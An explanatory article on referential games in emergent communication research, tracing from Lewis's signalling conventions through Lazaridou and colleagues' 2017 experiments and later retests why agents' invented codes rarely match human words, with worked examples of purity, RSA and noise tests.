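# Why the languages agents invent in referential games are hard for people to read, and how such messages are tied to natural language

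## How a referential game works, and why winning it does not require human words

A referential game is a cooperative task for two artificial agents, usually neural networks. One agent, the speaker, looks at an object and sends a message. The other, the listener, has to use the message to pick that object out of several candidates. The messages have no meaning at the start, so the agents have to settle on meanings by playing. Researchers call the resulting mapping between messages and objects an emergent language. In *Emergent Language*, Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2024) reviewed 181 publications on the subject and found that the referential game appeared in more of them than any other kind of game.

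Trained pairs of agents often win almost every round, yet a person who looks at their messages usually cannot tell what the messages are about. Some of the reasons depend on the particular networks and pictures, but a more basic one is that the rules reward the agents only for agreeing with each other, not with people.

### One round

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used about the simplest version. A round goes like this:

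1. The program draws two pictures at random from a large collection and marks one as the target. The other picture is the distractor.
2. The speaker receives both pictures and knows which one is the target.
3. The speaker picks one symbol from a fixed vocabulary and sends it. A symbol is only an index, such as "number 7".
4. The listener receives the symbol and the same two pictures, in random order, and points at one of them.
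5. If the listener points at the target, both agents score 1. Otherwise both score 0.

Because the order is random, the agents cannot win with a code for "left" and "right". They share no weights and learn only from this score.

The setup varies between papers. In *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games*, Havrylov and Titov (2017) gave the listener 127 distractors, hid the distractors from the speaker, and let the speaker send strings of up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. In the closely related reconstruction game, the listener has no candidates to choose from and must rebuild the object from the message.

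### Where the game comes from

The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) asked how a signal can acquire a meaning. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, retell his best-known example, the story of Paul Revere. The sexton of Boston's Old North Church can see how the British are coming, and Revere has to place the defences. The sexton hangs one lantern or two in the belfry. The lanterns do nothing by themselves, so everything depends on whether the two men use the same code:

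| | Revere reads one lantern as "land" | Revere reads one lantern as "sea" |
|---|---|---|
| **Sexton hangs one lantern for "land"** | both succeed | both fail |
| **Sexton hangs one lantern for "sea"** | both fail | both succeed |

Two cells of the table are equally good, and nothing about lanterns or armies gives a reason to choose one over the other. For Lewis, a convention is a regularity that people follow because they expect others to, even though a different one would have worked as well. He called a perfect match between the sender's rule and the receiver's rule a signalling system.

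Explicit agreement cannot explain the first convention of language, since the parties would need a language to negotiate in. Lewis proposed that people start with whatever seems natural to them, sometimes succeed, and then rely on the precedent. He assumed rational players who know a great deal about each other. As *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts, Brian Skyrms later replaced this assumption with natural selection and simple forms of learning. The neural versions of the game follow Skyrms's approach.

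### How reward changes the two agents

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, uses urns to explain the simplest kind of learning. The speaker has one urn for each state of the world, and each urn starts with one ball for every possible message. The listener has one urn for each message, and each starts with one ball for every possible act. Each player draws a ball at random from the relevant urn and does what it indicates. If the round succeeds, both players return their ball to its urn and add another of the same kind. Early successes happen by chance, but each one makes the same choices more likely in later rounds, so the players gradually settle on a code.

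Neural networks do the same with adjustable weights instead of balls. The speaker's weights turn a picture into a probability for each symbol, and the speaker draws one symbol from those probabilities. Training usually works backwards from the error, computing how a tiny change in each weight would have altered it. A discrete message blocks that calculation because the speaker can't send slightly more of symbol 7.

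The REINFORCE rule, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets round the block by using only the sampled message and the reward that followed:

change in weights ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log p(m | t)

Here p(m | t) is the probability the speaker gave to message m for target t, ∇ is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability, R is the reward, and b is a baseline, normally a running average of past rewards. The update makes the message more likely for that target if R is above b and less likely if it is below.

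Suppose the speaker gives each of three symbols a probability of one third, and the pair has been winning half its rounds, so b is 0.5. The speaker sends symbol 2. If we treat the scores that determine the probabilities as the weights and take a step of size 1, a win raises the probability of symbol 2 for that picture to about 0.45, and a loss lowers it to about 0.23.

The listener is easier to train. In the two-picture game it also samples its choice and learns by REINFORCE, but in many set-ups it learns by ordinary supervised training, because the correct candidate is known. The speaker gets harder to train as messages get longer. With 10,000 symbols and 14 positions there are about 10<sup>56</sup> possible messages, so any sample gives little information about the rest, and the listener keeps changing during training. For this reason Havrylov and Titov preferred a method that sends discrete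 symbols but uses a smooth approximation of them to compute the corrections.

With either method, the correction depends on whether the listener found the target, not on what a person would have called it.

### Counting the winning codes

Take three objects, an apple, a car and a dog, and a vocabulary of three symbols. To give English a chance, suppose that somebody has printed the labels "apple", "car" and "dog" on the symbols. The speaker can pair objects with symbols one to one in 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 ways:

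| Code | Sent for the apple | Sent for the car | Sent for the dog | Reward | Symbols that match English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "apple" | "car" | "dog" | full | 3 |
| 2 | "apple" | "dog" | "car" | full | 1 |
| 3 | "car" | "apple" | "dog" | full | 1 |
| 4 | "dog" | "car" | "apple" | full | 1 |
| 5 | "car" | "dog" | "apple" | full | 0 |
| 6 | "dog" | "apple" | "car" | full | 0 |

All six pairings earn full reward as long as the listener decodes with the pairing the speaker used. Skyrms (2008) notes in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers* that, in a game of this size, any permutation of the signals gives another signalling system, so the meaning is "purely conventional". At most one of the six matches human usage, and none does if the symbols are bare numbers, as they usually are.

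The game severely constrains the agents. With three objects and three symbols, there are 27 ways for the speaker to assign a symbol to each object, including those that reuse a symbol, and 27 ways for the listener to assign an object to each symbol. Only 6 of the 729 combinations win every round. The reward can push a pair of agents towards those 6, but it is the same for all of them.

The larger the vocabulary, the less likely agents are to arrive at the human code by chance. Five objects and five symbols allow 120 one-to-one codes, and ten of each allow 3,628,800. Ten objects and 100 symbols allow about 6 × 10<sup>19</sup>, not counting codes with synonyms. When there are as many symbols as objects, a random code matches the human naming on only one symbol on average, however large the vocabulary.

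The training loss doesn't favor human words either. Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, proved that it splits into two terms, first for the reconstruction game and then for a wider family that includes referential games. One term measures how uncertain the object remains once the message is known. The other measures how far the listener's interpretation of the messages is from the best possible interpretation of that speaker. Renaming every symbol for both agents at once changes neither term. Similarly, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that when systems describe a model's internal activations in English, the reconstruction objective does not itself require text that people can read.

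The six codes may not be equally likely to emerge. Reward does not favour the human code, but the starting weights, the way the network represents pictures and the choice of pictures may all favour some codes over others. Learning does not always produce one of the six, either. Skyrms describes "partial pooling", in which the speaker uses one symbol for two of the three objects and leaves another symbol unused. Neither player can then do better by changing alone, and simulated populations end up in partial pooling often enough to matter. People playing with English labels would choose code 1 immediately because they share a precedent, which agents that start from nothing lack unless someone trains it into them.

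### How little a message has to carry

The count was based on the speaker naming the object, which is often more than the game requires. A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question, and picking one of N equally likely candidates takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits. That is 1 bit for two pictures and 7 bits for 128, because seven halvings reduce 128 candidates to one.

Lazaridou and colleagues took their pictures from 463 concepts, such as cat, apple and car. Naming one of these concepts takes about 8.9 bits if all are equally likely, nearly nine times what the two-picture game requires. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that the agents could get by with two symbols if they compared something as crude as the average brightness of patches in the two pictures. Such a code would mean roughly "the lighter one"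 and would be unrelated to concepts such as cat.

There is some evidence that agents tend to communicate little more than the task requires. In *Entropy Minimization In Emergent Languages* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2020), a speaker helped a listener recover an eight-bit number. The listener already knew some of the digits, and in successful runs the messages carried little more than the missing ones.

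The minimum of 7 bits for 128 candidates is enough only if the speaker can see all the candidates and tailor the message to them. A speaker who sees only the target needs more. If the pair has sorted all pictures at random into 128 equal groups and the speaker sends the number of the target's group, on average about one distractor will fall into the same group, and the listener will be right about 63% of the time. With 14 bits, enough for 16,384 groups, the listener will be right more than 99% of the time. A string of 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000 could hold about 186 bits, which leaves plenty of room for English, but a random sorting that corresponds to no human concept would win just as well.

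### What people want from a message

Messages that people can't read cause practical problems. In *Towards More Human-Like AI Communication*, Brandizzi (2023) places human–machine interaction at the centre of the field and argues that it should happen in a medium people already know, usually ordinary language. Someone who works alongside an agent has to understand its requests and reports without learning a private code. Someone who supervises a team of agents also needs to check what they tell each other, and a log of numbered symbols shows that they exchanged messages but not what the messages meant.

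"Interpretable" can mean several things here, and it helps to keep them apart.

A message is *predictive* if it depends on what the speaker saw and changes what the listener does. Lazaridou and Baroni discuss measures of these two properties, known as positive signalling and positive listening. An experimenter can test positive listening by changing the message and checking whether the listener's choice changes. All six codes in the table pass this test.

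A code is *learnable* if a person who studies enough rounds can work out what its symbols stand for. Freeborn cites experiments in which human players learned invented codes and applied the parts to new combinations. Anyone could learn any of the six codes in a few minutes. Almost nobody could learn the 16,384 random groups, since no group gives a clue to the next.

A person who learns a code from outside can also be right about what the messages convey but wrong about how the listener uses them. Freeborn describes a game in which one signal distinguishes a dress from a suit and another distinguishes red from blue. A person would read the pair as two words, but the standard reinforcement listener learns each pair as a single unit, and if it loses one signal it loses the information in the other as well.

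Finally, a message can be *readable at first sight*. The natural way to check this is to have a person take the listener's place and try to find the target with no training in the code. Only code 1 passes this human-listener test. Code 2 is arguably worse than bare numbers, because a person who sees "car" will confidently pick the car when the target is the dog.

### Two kinds of grounding

When researchers say that a language needs "grounding", as they often do, they can mean two things. Grounding in perception ties symbols to what the agents see. For example, symbol 7 is grounded in perception if it goes with dogs and nothing else. Peters and colleagues use this sense when they call a language grounded if it is tightly bound to objects and concepts in its environment. Grounding in natural language means training or translating so that the messages carry the meanings people give the same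 words. All six codes in the table are grounded in perception, but only code 1 is also grounded in natural language.

An agent can also learn to write messages that resemble English without giving the words their English meanings. Havrylov and Titov pushed the speaker's messages towards the statistics of English captions, which cut the pair's success rate from 95.65% to 52.51%, and they warned that the word "red" might still stand for blue. Their more direct method was to train the speaker on image captioning as well, so that part of its training taught it to use the words a person had written for an image.

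## One symbol for one of two pictures: the 2017 game and its test on people

Lazaridou and colleagues posted the two-picture game in 2016 and presented it in 2017 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They trained pairs of agents in several configurations and examined the codes the agents developed. The researchers then tried to bring those codes closer to human language by changing what the agents saw and by teaching the speaker a hundred English nouns. Finally, they asked people to play the listener.

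### The pictures and the two speakers

The game's 463 concepts come from a list that McRae and colleagues published in 2005. The list groups them into 20 general categories, such as animal, vehicle and weapon. For each concept, Lazaridou and colleagues picked 100 photographs at random from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that people have labelled. The two photographs in a round always show different concepts.

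The agents receive each photograph only as a list of numbers from VGG, a vision network already trained to recognise ImageNet's categories. In some runs they get the network's final output, 1,000 numbers that amount to a guess about the category. In others they get 4,096 numbers from the layer just before it. Dessì, Kharitonov and Baroni (2021), in *Interpretable agent communication from scratch*, point out that systems built this way rely on a large amount of human labelling before the game starts. Such a network already produces similar numbers for two photographs of dogs, so if the agents' code groups dogs together, the game may have had little to do with it.

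The listener converts each picture and the incoming symbol into lists of 50 numbers, measures how well the symbol's list matches each picture's list, and tends to point at the better match. For the speaker, Lazaridou and colleagues tried two designs:

- The *agnostic* speaker converts the two pictures into lists of 50 numbers, joins the lists end to end and feeds them to an ordinary layer that gives every symbol in the vocabulary a score.
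- The *informed* speaker lines the two lists up and compares them position by position. It has 20 small filters, each of which combines a number from the target with the matching number from the distractor, and it scores the symbols from the results.

The agnostic speaker could in principle learn to make the same comparisons as the informed speaker, whose design only biases it towards comparing the two pictures from the start. Both designs had a vocabulary of either 10 or 100 symbols.

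### Two symbols are enough to win

After 50,000 training iterations, every pair won 99% or 100% of its test games, regardless of its speaker, its vocabulary or the numbers used to represent the pictures. Pairs with the informed speaker reached this level sooner.

The speakers' codes differed much more than their scores. The agnostic speaker used only 2 symbols, even when it had 100 to choose from. The informed speaker used all 10 symbols of the small vocabulary and either 38 or 58 of the large one. Some of those might have been synonyms, so Lazaridou and colleagues tabulated how often the speaker sent each symbol for each pair of pictures, and measured how many independent patterns of use it took to reproduce the table. It took about 50 for the informed speaker's code, whereas a two-word code full of synonyms would take one or two.

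From inspecting examples, Lazaridou and colleagues thought the agnostic speaker's two symbols roughly separated living from non-living things, but that distinction alone can't explain why the agents won 99% of their games. Suppose half of the concepts were living things and the symbol indicated only which kind the target was. In half of all rounds both pictures would be of the same kind, the listener would have to guess, and the pair would win about 75% of its games. The choice of symbol must therefore also depend on the distractor, with a meaning closer to "the one with more of some property". If animals tend to have more of that property, they will mostly get the same symbol, and the code will look like "living" and "non-living" to anyone who tallies symbols by object.

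A comparison of this kind supplies the one bit that the game requires, and an early pilot had already produced this strategy. In *Towards Multi-Agent Communication-Based Language Learning* (2016), the researchers restricted the speaker to two symbols as a sanity check, looked at its weights, and concluded that it was "in a sense 'cheating'". They added that such strategies are the best available with only two symbols.

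Training on the two-picture game also does little to prepare agents for harder games. Dessì and colleagues varied the number of distractors in training for agents whose speaker saw only the target. When tested on 128 candidates, the agents trained with one distractor won 7.3% of their games, and those trained with 127 won 81.5%. The agents trained with one distractor also did worse when tested with one distractor and unfamiliar kinds of object, winning 87.2% against 99.4%. Dessì and colleagues also trained the informed speaker's design with 127 distractors, using a newer vision network. It won 31.2% of its games, where guessing would win 0.8%.

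### Purity, and how far it is from chance

To measure whether the symbols matched human categories, Lazaridou and colleagues assigned each object to the symbol that the speaker sent most often when that object was the target. Objects with the same symbol form a cluster. If the code follows human categories, bayonets and guns should end up in one cluster, and cows in another. The score is called purity:

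purity = (1/N) × Σ<sub>k</sub> max<sub>j</sub> |ω<sub>k</sub> ∩ c<sub>j</sub>|

Here N is the number of objects, ω<sub>k</sub> is the set of objects in cluster k, and c<sub>j</sub> is the set of objects in human category j. Purity is the fraction of all objects that belong to the most common category in their cluster. Stanford NLP's *Evaluation of clustering* gives an example with 17 objects in three clusters, whose most common categories account for 5, 4 and 3 objects, so purity is 12/17, or about 0.71.

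The best run, in which an informed speaker used 58 symbols, had a purity of 46%. This means that someone who knew only the most common category for each symbol would guess the right category for 46% of the objects.

Purity scores are inflated for codes with many symbols. As Stanford NLP notes, purity reaches 1 if every item has its own cluster. Comparing it with the purity of a random code that uses its symbols equally often corrects for this. Lazaridou and colleagues report this comparison beside each purity, described as the observed purity minus the chance purity, and for the best run it is 27 points.

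That column is probably mislabelled. For one agnostic run it lists a distance of 15 points beside a purity of 21%, which would put chance at 6%. But two symbols make at most two clusters, so the 21% of objects that match their cluster's most common category come from at most two categories, and the larger of these holds at least 10.5% of all objects. Any code, even a random one, has a purity at least as high as the largest category's share, so chance can't be below 10.5% and the distance can't be 15 points.

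The figures make sense if the column holds the chance level itself. Chance would then rise steadily with the number of symbols, from 15% with 2 symbols to 27% with 58, which agrees with the levels implied by the variant with different pictures, described below (16% with 2 symbols, 24% with 43). The best run would then have beaten chance by 19 points, not 27.

| Speaker | Vocabulary | Symbols used | Games won | Purity | Published chance figure | Points above chance if that figure is the chance level |
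|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, final-layer pictures | 100 | 58 | 100% | 46% | 27 | 19 |
| Informed, earlier-layer pictures | 100 | 38 | 100% | 41% | 23 | 18 |
| Informed, final-layer pictures | 10 | 10 | 100% | 35% | 18 | 17 |
| Informed, earlier-layer pictures | 10 | 10 | 100% | 32% | 17 | 15 |
| Agnostic, all four runs | 10 or 100 | 2 | 99% | 19–21% | 15 | 4–6 |

Either way, the informed speaker's symbols are related to human categories. Lazaridou and colleagues report that all the purities are significantly above chance. The correction matters most for the agnostic speaker, whose two symbols turn out to be barely related to the 20 categories.

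High purity would not by itself make a language readable. The categories are broad, so a speaker with one symbol for all mammals and another for all vehicles would score well without having a word for "dog". The score also requires a ready-made list of categories, and it doesn't show what a particular symbol means. Researchers still have to work that out largely by hand. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) makes the same point and presents a way to reduce the labour.

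### Different pictures of the same thing

If both agents see the same photographs, they can coordinate on any detail in them, such as a bright corner. Lazaridou and colleagues reasoned from game theory that players can coordinate only on what they both know and know that the other knows. So they removed the shared details by showing the speaker and the listener different photographs of the same two concepts. If the target was a dog, the speaker might see a Chihuahua and the listener a Boston terrier. The agents could then use only what the two photographs had in common.

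The agents still coordinated, though the agnostic speaker had more trouble, winning 92% of its games with the larger vocabulary and 98% with the smaller one. The informed speaker won all of its games, and its purity went up a little:

| Informed speaker, earlier-layer pictures | Same photographs | Different photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Purity, vocabulary of 100 | 41% | 45% |
| Purity, vocabulary of 10 | 32% | 37% |

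With the larger vocabulary, the distance from chance in the new game is 21 points. That is a drop from 23 if the heading of the earlier column is correct, or a rise from 18 if the column actually lists the chance level. The small rise is more likely. Lazaridou and colleagues' verdict on their conference slides was "It kinda, sorta, works!" When they drew a map of the objects, with similar-looking ones close together, and coloured each by its symbol, the colours formed clearer patches than before.

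The variant has two problems. It depends on human labels, since somebody has to know that both photographs show dogs, and Dessì and colleagues consider this a severe limitation. It also didn't achieve its purpose. In *How agents see things*, Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018) found that agents trained on either version could still play successfully when random noise replaced the pictures.

### Teaching the speaker a hundred nouns

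Even if a code had perfect purity, people would still see only numbered symbols. To tie the symbols to English, Lazaridou and colleagues borrowed an idea from AlphaGo, the Go program that had combined games against itself with learning from human games. At each training step, their speaker either played a round of the referential game or tried to name what an ImageNet photograph showed, with equal probability.

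In the naming task, the speaker was trained by supervised learning to choose among 100 of the 463 object names. The game's vocabulary also had 100 symbols, one for each name. Both tasks used the same layer to convert pictures into 50 numbers, so a correction after a naming mistake also changed how the speaker represented pictures in the game. The hope was that it would come to send the symbol for "dog" when the target was a dog. The listener had no naming training and had to learn what the symbols meant by playing the game.

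With the lessons, the agents still reached full coordination after 10,000 steps, about half of which were rounds of play. The speaker now used 88 symbols, and purity rose to 70%, which Lazaridou and colleagues put at 37 points above chance. Many symbols could also be read directly as object names. In 632 test pairs, the target was an object whose name the speaker had been taught, and in 47% of them it sent exactly that name. Random choice would have produced the right name 1% of the time.

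In the other 53% the speaker sent something else, and since the pair won practically every game, the listener must have understood it. A single wrong label could be an understandable slip, such as "cat" for a small dog. But the listener was learning how the speaker used its symbols, so the reward never penalised such slips. Only the naming lessons pushed the speaker towards English, and in the game they had to compete with whatever else distinguished the two pictures.

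Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, compared several schedules for lessons and play, including the coin toss of 2017, which they call "random updates". In one experiment, agents had ten words for ten values of a single property, and human data covered four of the words. Agents that learned those four words first then found sensible uses for the other six by playing. Agents that played first settled on a working code, but the later lessons corrected the four words without adjusting the rest, so some values ended up with two words and the code stopped working.

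That favours training on human data first, but agents also benefit from returning to that data later. In a game with photographs and English descriptions, Lowe and colleagues found that training on human data and then only playing the game worked much worse than schedules that kept returning to the data. A period of play usually made the agents worse at understanding English, but the next period of training on human data more than made up for the loss. The differences among schedules that kept mixing the two were fairly small. Later systems also mixed them, but used whole captions instead of single nouns.

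### People in the listener's place

Knowing 100 nouns is of limited use if the speaker can talk only about those 100 things. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore trained a new pair, giving the speaker the same training in naming but using other pictures in the game. These came from ReferItGame, a collection of photographs in which people had described particular regions for others to find. The researchers cut out 10,000 random pairs of regions, with one region in each pair as the target and the other as the distractor. The agents coordinated perfectly after 15,000 steps and used all 100 symbols.

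For each symbol, the researchers randomly drew three picture pairs for which the speaker had sent that symbol and the listener had found the target. Two symbols had only two such pairs, so the total was 298. The researchers replaced each symbol with its noun, showed people the word and the two pictures, and asked them to choose the picture most related to the word. Ten people judged each pair.

Participants chose the target 68% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between words gave very strong evidence that the word helped (z = 16.75).

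Many of the successes involved words that didn't name the target. For a stretch of sea the speaker sent "dolphin", and all ten participants picked the sea. For a patch of land it sent "fence", and eight of the ten picked correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues call the link metonymic, after the figure of speech that refers to a thing by something associated with it, and compare it to the way words shift their meanings in human languages. A plainer explanation is that photographs of dolphins mostly show water, so "dolphin" may well be the closest match to a picture of the sea among the network's 100 nouns. The participants could then pick the sea because they know dolphins live there.

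### How much is 68%?

The effect is certainly real, but it isn't large. Someone who knew the answer in only 36% of rounds and guessed in the rest would be expected to score 68%. The trained listener, given the same word and the same two pictures, was right essentially every time. People therefore missed most of what the agents communicated, even after the lessons.

However, the test was hard for the speaker. Lazaridou and colleagues checked the descriptions that people had written for the ReferItGame pictures, and these contained at least one of the speaker's 100 nouns in only 25 of the 298 pairs (8%). For nearly all the pairs, the speaker had to use a word that referred to the picture indirectly at best. The 25 pairs can't account for the result, because even if every participant had got all of them right, the success rate on the other 273 would still have been about 65%. People can evidently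 get some information from a loosely related word.

This result falls well short of showing that the agents had learned to use English. Participants chose between only two random pictures, so a faint association was often enough to pick the right one. "Dolphin" is enough to identify a picture of the sea when the other shows land, but it would help little if the other showed a harbour. The test also used people only as listeners. Nobody described a picture to the trained listener using the speaker's 100 nouns, and a listener that had learned "dolphin" purely from play might have interpreted it quite differently.

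The biggest gap in the experiment is that Lazaridou and colleagues don't report how well people understand the words of a network trained only to name pictures, without playing the game. Such a network would also have had to choose one of its 100 nouns for the sea, and it might have chosen "dolphin" too. If people did as well with its words, the 68% would be due to the naming lessons alone. If they did better, playing the game would have been making the words less readable. Without this comparison, the result can't separate the effect of the game from that of the labels. In their later survey, Lazaridou and Baroni describe the words from this experiment, even those for things the speaker had no lessons in, as "generally interpretable by humans". That is generous, since people had only two pictures to choose from and were wrong about a third of the time.

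## What the symbols refer to: the retest with random noise

Lazaridou and colleagues judged their agents' code by counting which symbols went with which objects. Such counts don't show how the agents represent the photographs inside their networks, which Bouchacourt and Baroni examined in 2018. They rebuilt both versions of the two-picture game, one where the two agents see the same photographs and one where they see different ones. They kept the informed speaker and a vocabulary of 100 symbols, and trained each version from 100 random seeds (different sets of starting weights).

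In the repetition, 96 of the 100 runs with the same photographs won more than 80% of their games. With different photographs only 19 did, although Lazaridou and colleagues had reported a perfect score for the informed speaker in that version.

### Comparing what two networks see

An agent turns a photograph's 4,096 input numbers into a much shorter list of its own, so the two lists can't be compared number by number. Bouchacourt and Baroni borrowed a method from neuroscience, representational similarity analysis (RSA), which compares relations between pictures:

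1. Take a set of pictures and collect the list of numbers that each system has for each picture.
2. Within each system, measure how similar every pair of pictures is. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point the same way, 0 for unrelated lists and −1 for opposite ones.
3. Rank the pairs in each system from most to least similar.
4. Correlate the rankings. A score of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

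Here is an invented example with two dogs and a car:

| Pair | Input | Speaker | Listener | Rank in input | Rank in both agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog A and dog B | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 1 | 2 |
| Dog A and the car | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 2 | 1 |
| Dog B and the car | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 3 | 3 |

The agents rank the pairs identically, so their RSA score with each other is 1. The score between the speaker and the input is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. With n = 3 and differences of 1, 1 and 0, it comes to 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. The agents agree perfectly even though both represent dog A as more similar to a car than to another dog.

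Bouchacourt and Baroni ran this analysis on 4,610 photographs the agents had not trained on, which makes about 10.6 million pairs. They expected both agents to stay close to the input, since the vision network already separates concepts. But in the 96 successful runs, the agents scored 0.98 with each other and 0.33 with the input. In the four failed runs, the agents scored 0.39 with each other but stayed closer to the input, at 0.58 for the speaker and 0.42 for the listener.

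Pictures of the same concept looked less alike to the agents than they do in the input. This rules out a harmless explanation for the lower score, that agents that never have to tell one dog from another stop distinguishing dogs, because the pictures would then look more alike. In the input, two pictures of one concept were on average 1.94 standard deviations more similar than a typical pair, compared with only 0.57 for the speaker.

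Two photographs of avocados were one of the pairs that shifted most. Their similarity was 0.82 in the input, −0.27 for the speaker and −0.59 for the listener. The similarity between a photograph of a cabin in a field and one of a telephone rose from 0.02 in the input to 0.94 for the speaker and 0.95 for the listener.

Using different photographs reduced the drift but did not remove it. The agents then scored 0.90 with each other and about 0.4 with the input, and same-concept similarity fell to 1.07 instead of 0.57.

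### Noise in place of photographs

If the agents were comparing low-level properties of their input, they shouldn't need photographs at all. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested this by giving trained agents lists of random numbers in place of the vision network's output. Guessing would win 50% of the games:

| Trained on | Tested on the same photographs | Tested on different photographs | Tested on noise |
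|---|---|---|---|
| Same photographs | 100% | 72% | 95% |
| Different photographs | 98% | 83% | 87% |

Both kinds of agent did better when the sender and receiver saw the same noise than when they saw two different photographs of the same thing. Receiving identical numbers as input helped them.

The retest result fits comparative messages, which mean "the one with more of some property". Random lists differ from each other in any measurable property, so a code like this also works on them.

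In a further test, Bouchacourt and Baroni drew 1,000 pairs of random number lists and showed the speaker each pair twice, with a different list as the target each time. The speaker's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of the pairs. They took this as a sign that the speaker was comparing the two inputs rather than describing the target by itself.

The change in symbol alone proves little, because a speaker that named its targets would also switch symbols when the target switched from a dog to a car. The evidence is how often the symbol changed. If the symbol depends only on the target, two targets drawn at random get the same symbol with probability Σp², where p is the share of targets that get each symbol. With 100 symbols, this probability is at least 1/100, so a naming speaker would change its symbol in at most 99% of pairs, and would reach 99% only if it used all 100 symbols equally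 often. The 2017 speaker used 38 symbols in this configuration, which lowers the limit to about 97%. A speaker that sends one symbol for "more of this" and another for "less of this" has no such limit.

Bouchacourt and Baroni concluded that the agents had extracted no concept-level information. The noise test supports a slightly weaker claim, that the code works without concepts. Random numbers are far from anything the agents met in training, and a code that compares low-level properties can still correlate with categories, a correlation the 2017 purity scores did show. The RSA scores come from real photographs, so they are better evidence that the agents had lost much of what makes two avocados alike.

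### Why the game permits it

Ben Zion, Carmeli and colleagues (2024) offered a mathematical explanation in *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*. They call a code semantically consistent if two inputs that get the same message are, on average, closer to each other than two random inputs. For a game with one distractor, they proved that the best speaker minimises Σp², the same sum as above. This sum depends only on how many inputs share each message, so any sorting of the inputs into equal groups is optimal, even an arbitrary one. In the reconstruction game, the listener's best guess is the average of all inputs that share the message, so the loss is the spread within each group, and every optimal code is semantically consistent.

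The proof assumes an unlimited listener and a speaker that sees only the target, so it doesn't strictly cover the 2017 game, in which the speaker sees both pictures. Trained agents also grouped images less arbitrarily than the theory allows. On images of handwritten digits, Ben Zion and colleagues found that groups from the referential game had 31% less spread than random groups of the same sizes, compared with 64% less for groups from the reconstruction game. On images of coloured shapes, the reductions were 18% and 48%. They measured spread by the distance between pixel values, which is only a rough stand-in for what people find similar.

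A better vision network doesn't solve the problem. In *The Curious Case of Representational Alignment*, Kouwenhoven, van Dijk and colleagues (2024) repeated the test with DINOv2, a much newer network. The agents' representations again moved towards each other and away from the input, and the agents again succeeded on noise. The researchers then added a penalty to the training loss that grew as the RSA scores fell, both between the agents and between each agent and the input. The drift stopped and the agents won as many games as before, but they still beat chance on noise. They also got no better at pairs of photographs that differ only in how the same things are arranged, such as a tree smashed into a car and a car smashed into a tree. Keeping an agent's representations close to the input therefore does not ensure that its messages are about what the pictures show.

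### Altering the pictures

In *The emergence of visual semantics through communication games*, Mihai and Hare (2021) call the agents' shortcut hashing. A hash is a short code computed from the raw data, and it identifies a picture without describing anything in it. They used Havrylov and Titov's game, with 127 distractors and messages of up to five symbols, on small photographs from ten classes such as cars and birds.

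To stop the agents from identifying images by their pixel fingerprints, the researchers gave each agent its own randomly cropped and recoloured copy of the target, so the pixels no longer matched. Both copies come from one photograph, so this needs no human labels, unlike the 2017 version with two different dogs. In some runs the speaker also had to work out how far its picture had been rotated, which is hard without recognising the object. Other runs started from a self-supervised vision network, which learns from unlabelled pictures, for example by matching altered copies of the same one.

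To measure the effect, Mihai and Hare had the listener rank all 128 candidates and checked where pictures of the target's class ranked. If a message conveyed the class perfectly, pictures of that class would fill the top five places and have an average rank of about 7. If a message identified only the target picture and not its class, they expected an average rank of 60 and about one picture of the class in the top five. That last number should be about 1.4, because some other pictures of the class would fall in the four places below the target by chance.

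| Vision network and game | Target ranked first | Pictures of its class in the top five | Average rank of its class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human labels, then fixed | 90% | 1.86 | 46 |
| Learned during the game | 94% | 1.50 | 57 |
| Learned during the game, separately altered copies | 72% | 2.00 | 42 |
| The same, plus the rotation task | 53% | 2.22 | 37 |
| Self-supervised start, milder alterations, rotation task | 84% | 2.19 | 40 |

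Without altered copies of the images, the pair that learned its own vision used messages that nearly identified individual images. Altered copies brought the pair to about the level of the network trained on human labels, but the pair won fewer games. The setup in the last row is the best compromise.

Even the code that matched image classes most closely mostly conveyed other information. In the fourth row, the listener ranked the target in its top five 92% of the time, compared with the 36% expected if messages conveyed only the class. The other information could be sensible attributes such as colour, or a more robust fingerprint of the image. Mihai and Hare suspected a mixture but could not tell the two apart.

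Dessì and colleagues tried the same kind of alteration at a much larger scale. Their agents learned to see from scratch on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, again with 127 distractors, and sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 2,048. They then repeated the noise test with images of random pixels, where guessing would win 0.8% of games.

| Copies altered in training | Vision network | Wins on new photographs | Wins on noise | Symbol–category score |
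|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | One for each agent | 91.2% | 43.4% | 0.50 |
| No | Shared | 92.8% | 84.7% | not above chance |
| Yes | One for each agent | 81.5% | 0.8% | 0.58 |
| Yes | Shared | 82.2% | 0.8% | 0.56 |

All four pairs faced 127 distractors, so a harder choice did not by itself produce readable symbols. The alterations made the symbols readable but lowered the share of games won by about ten points.

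The last column is normalised mutual information, which measures how much information a symbol gives about a picture's category, on a scale from 0 to 1. Like purity, it is inflated when a code has many symbols. The test had about 50,000 photographs, or some 24 per symbol, and a code that assigned 2,048 symbols at random and equally often would already score about 0.5. The chance level is lower for codes that use their symbols unevenly, and Dessì and colleagues found 0.58 to be significantly above chance. It was also close to the 0.59 they got from an algorithm designed to cluster pictures. Still, 0.58 is only a modest improvement over chance, even though it is more than half of the maximum score.

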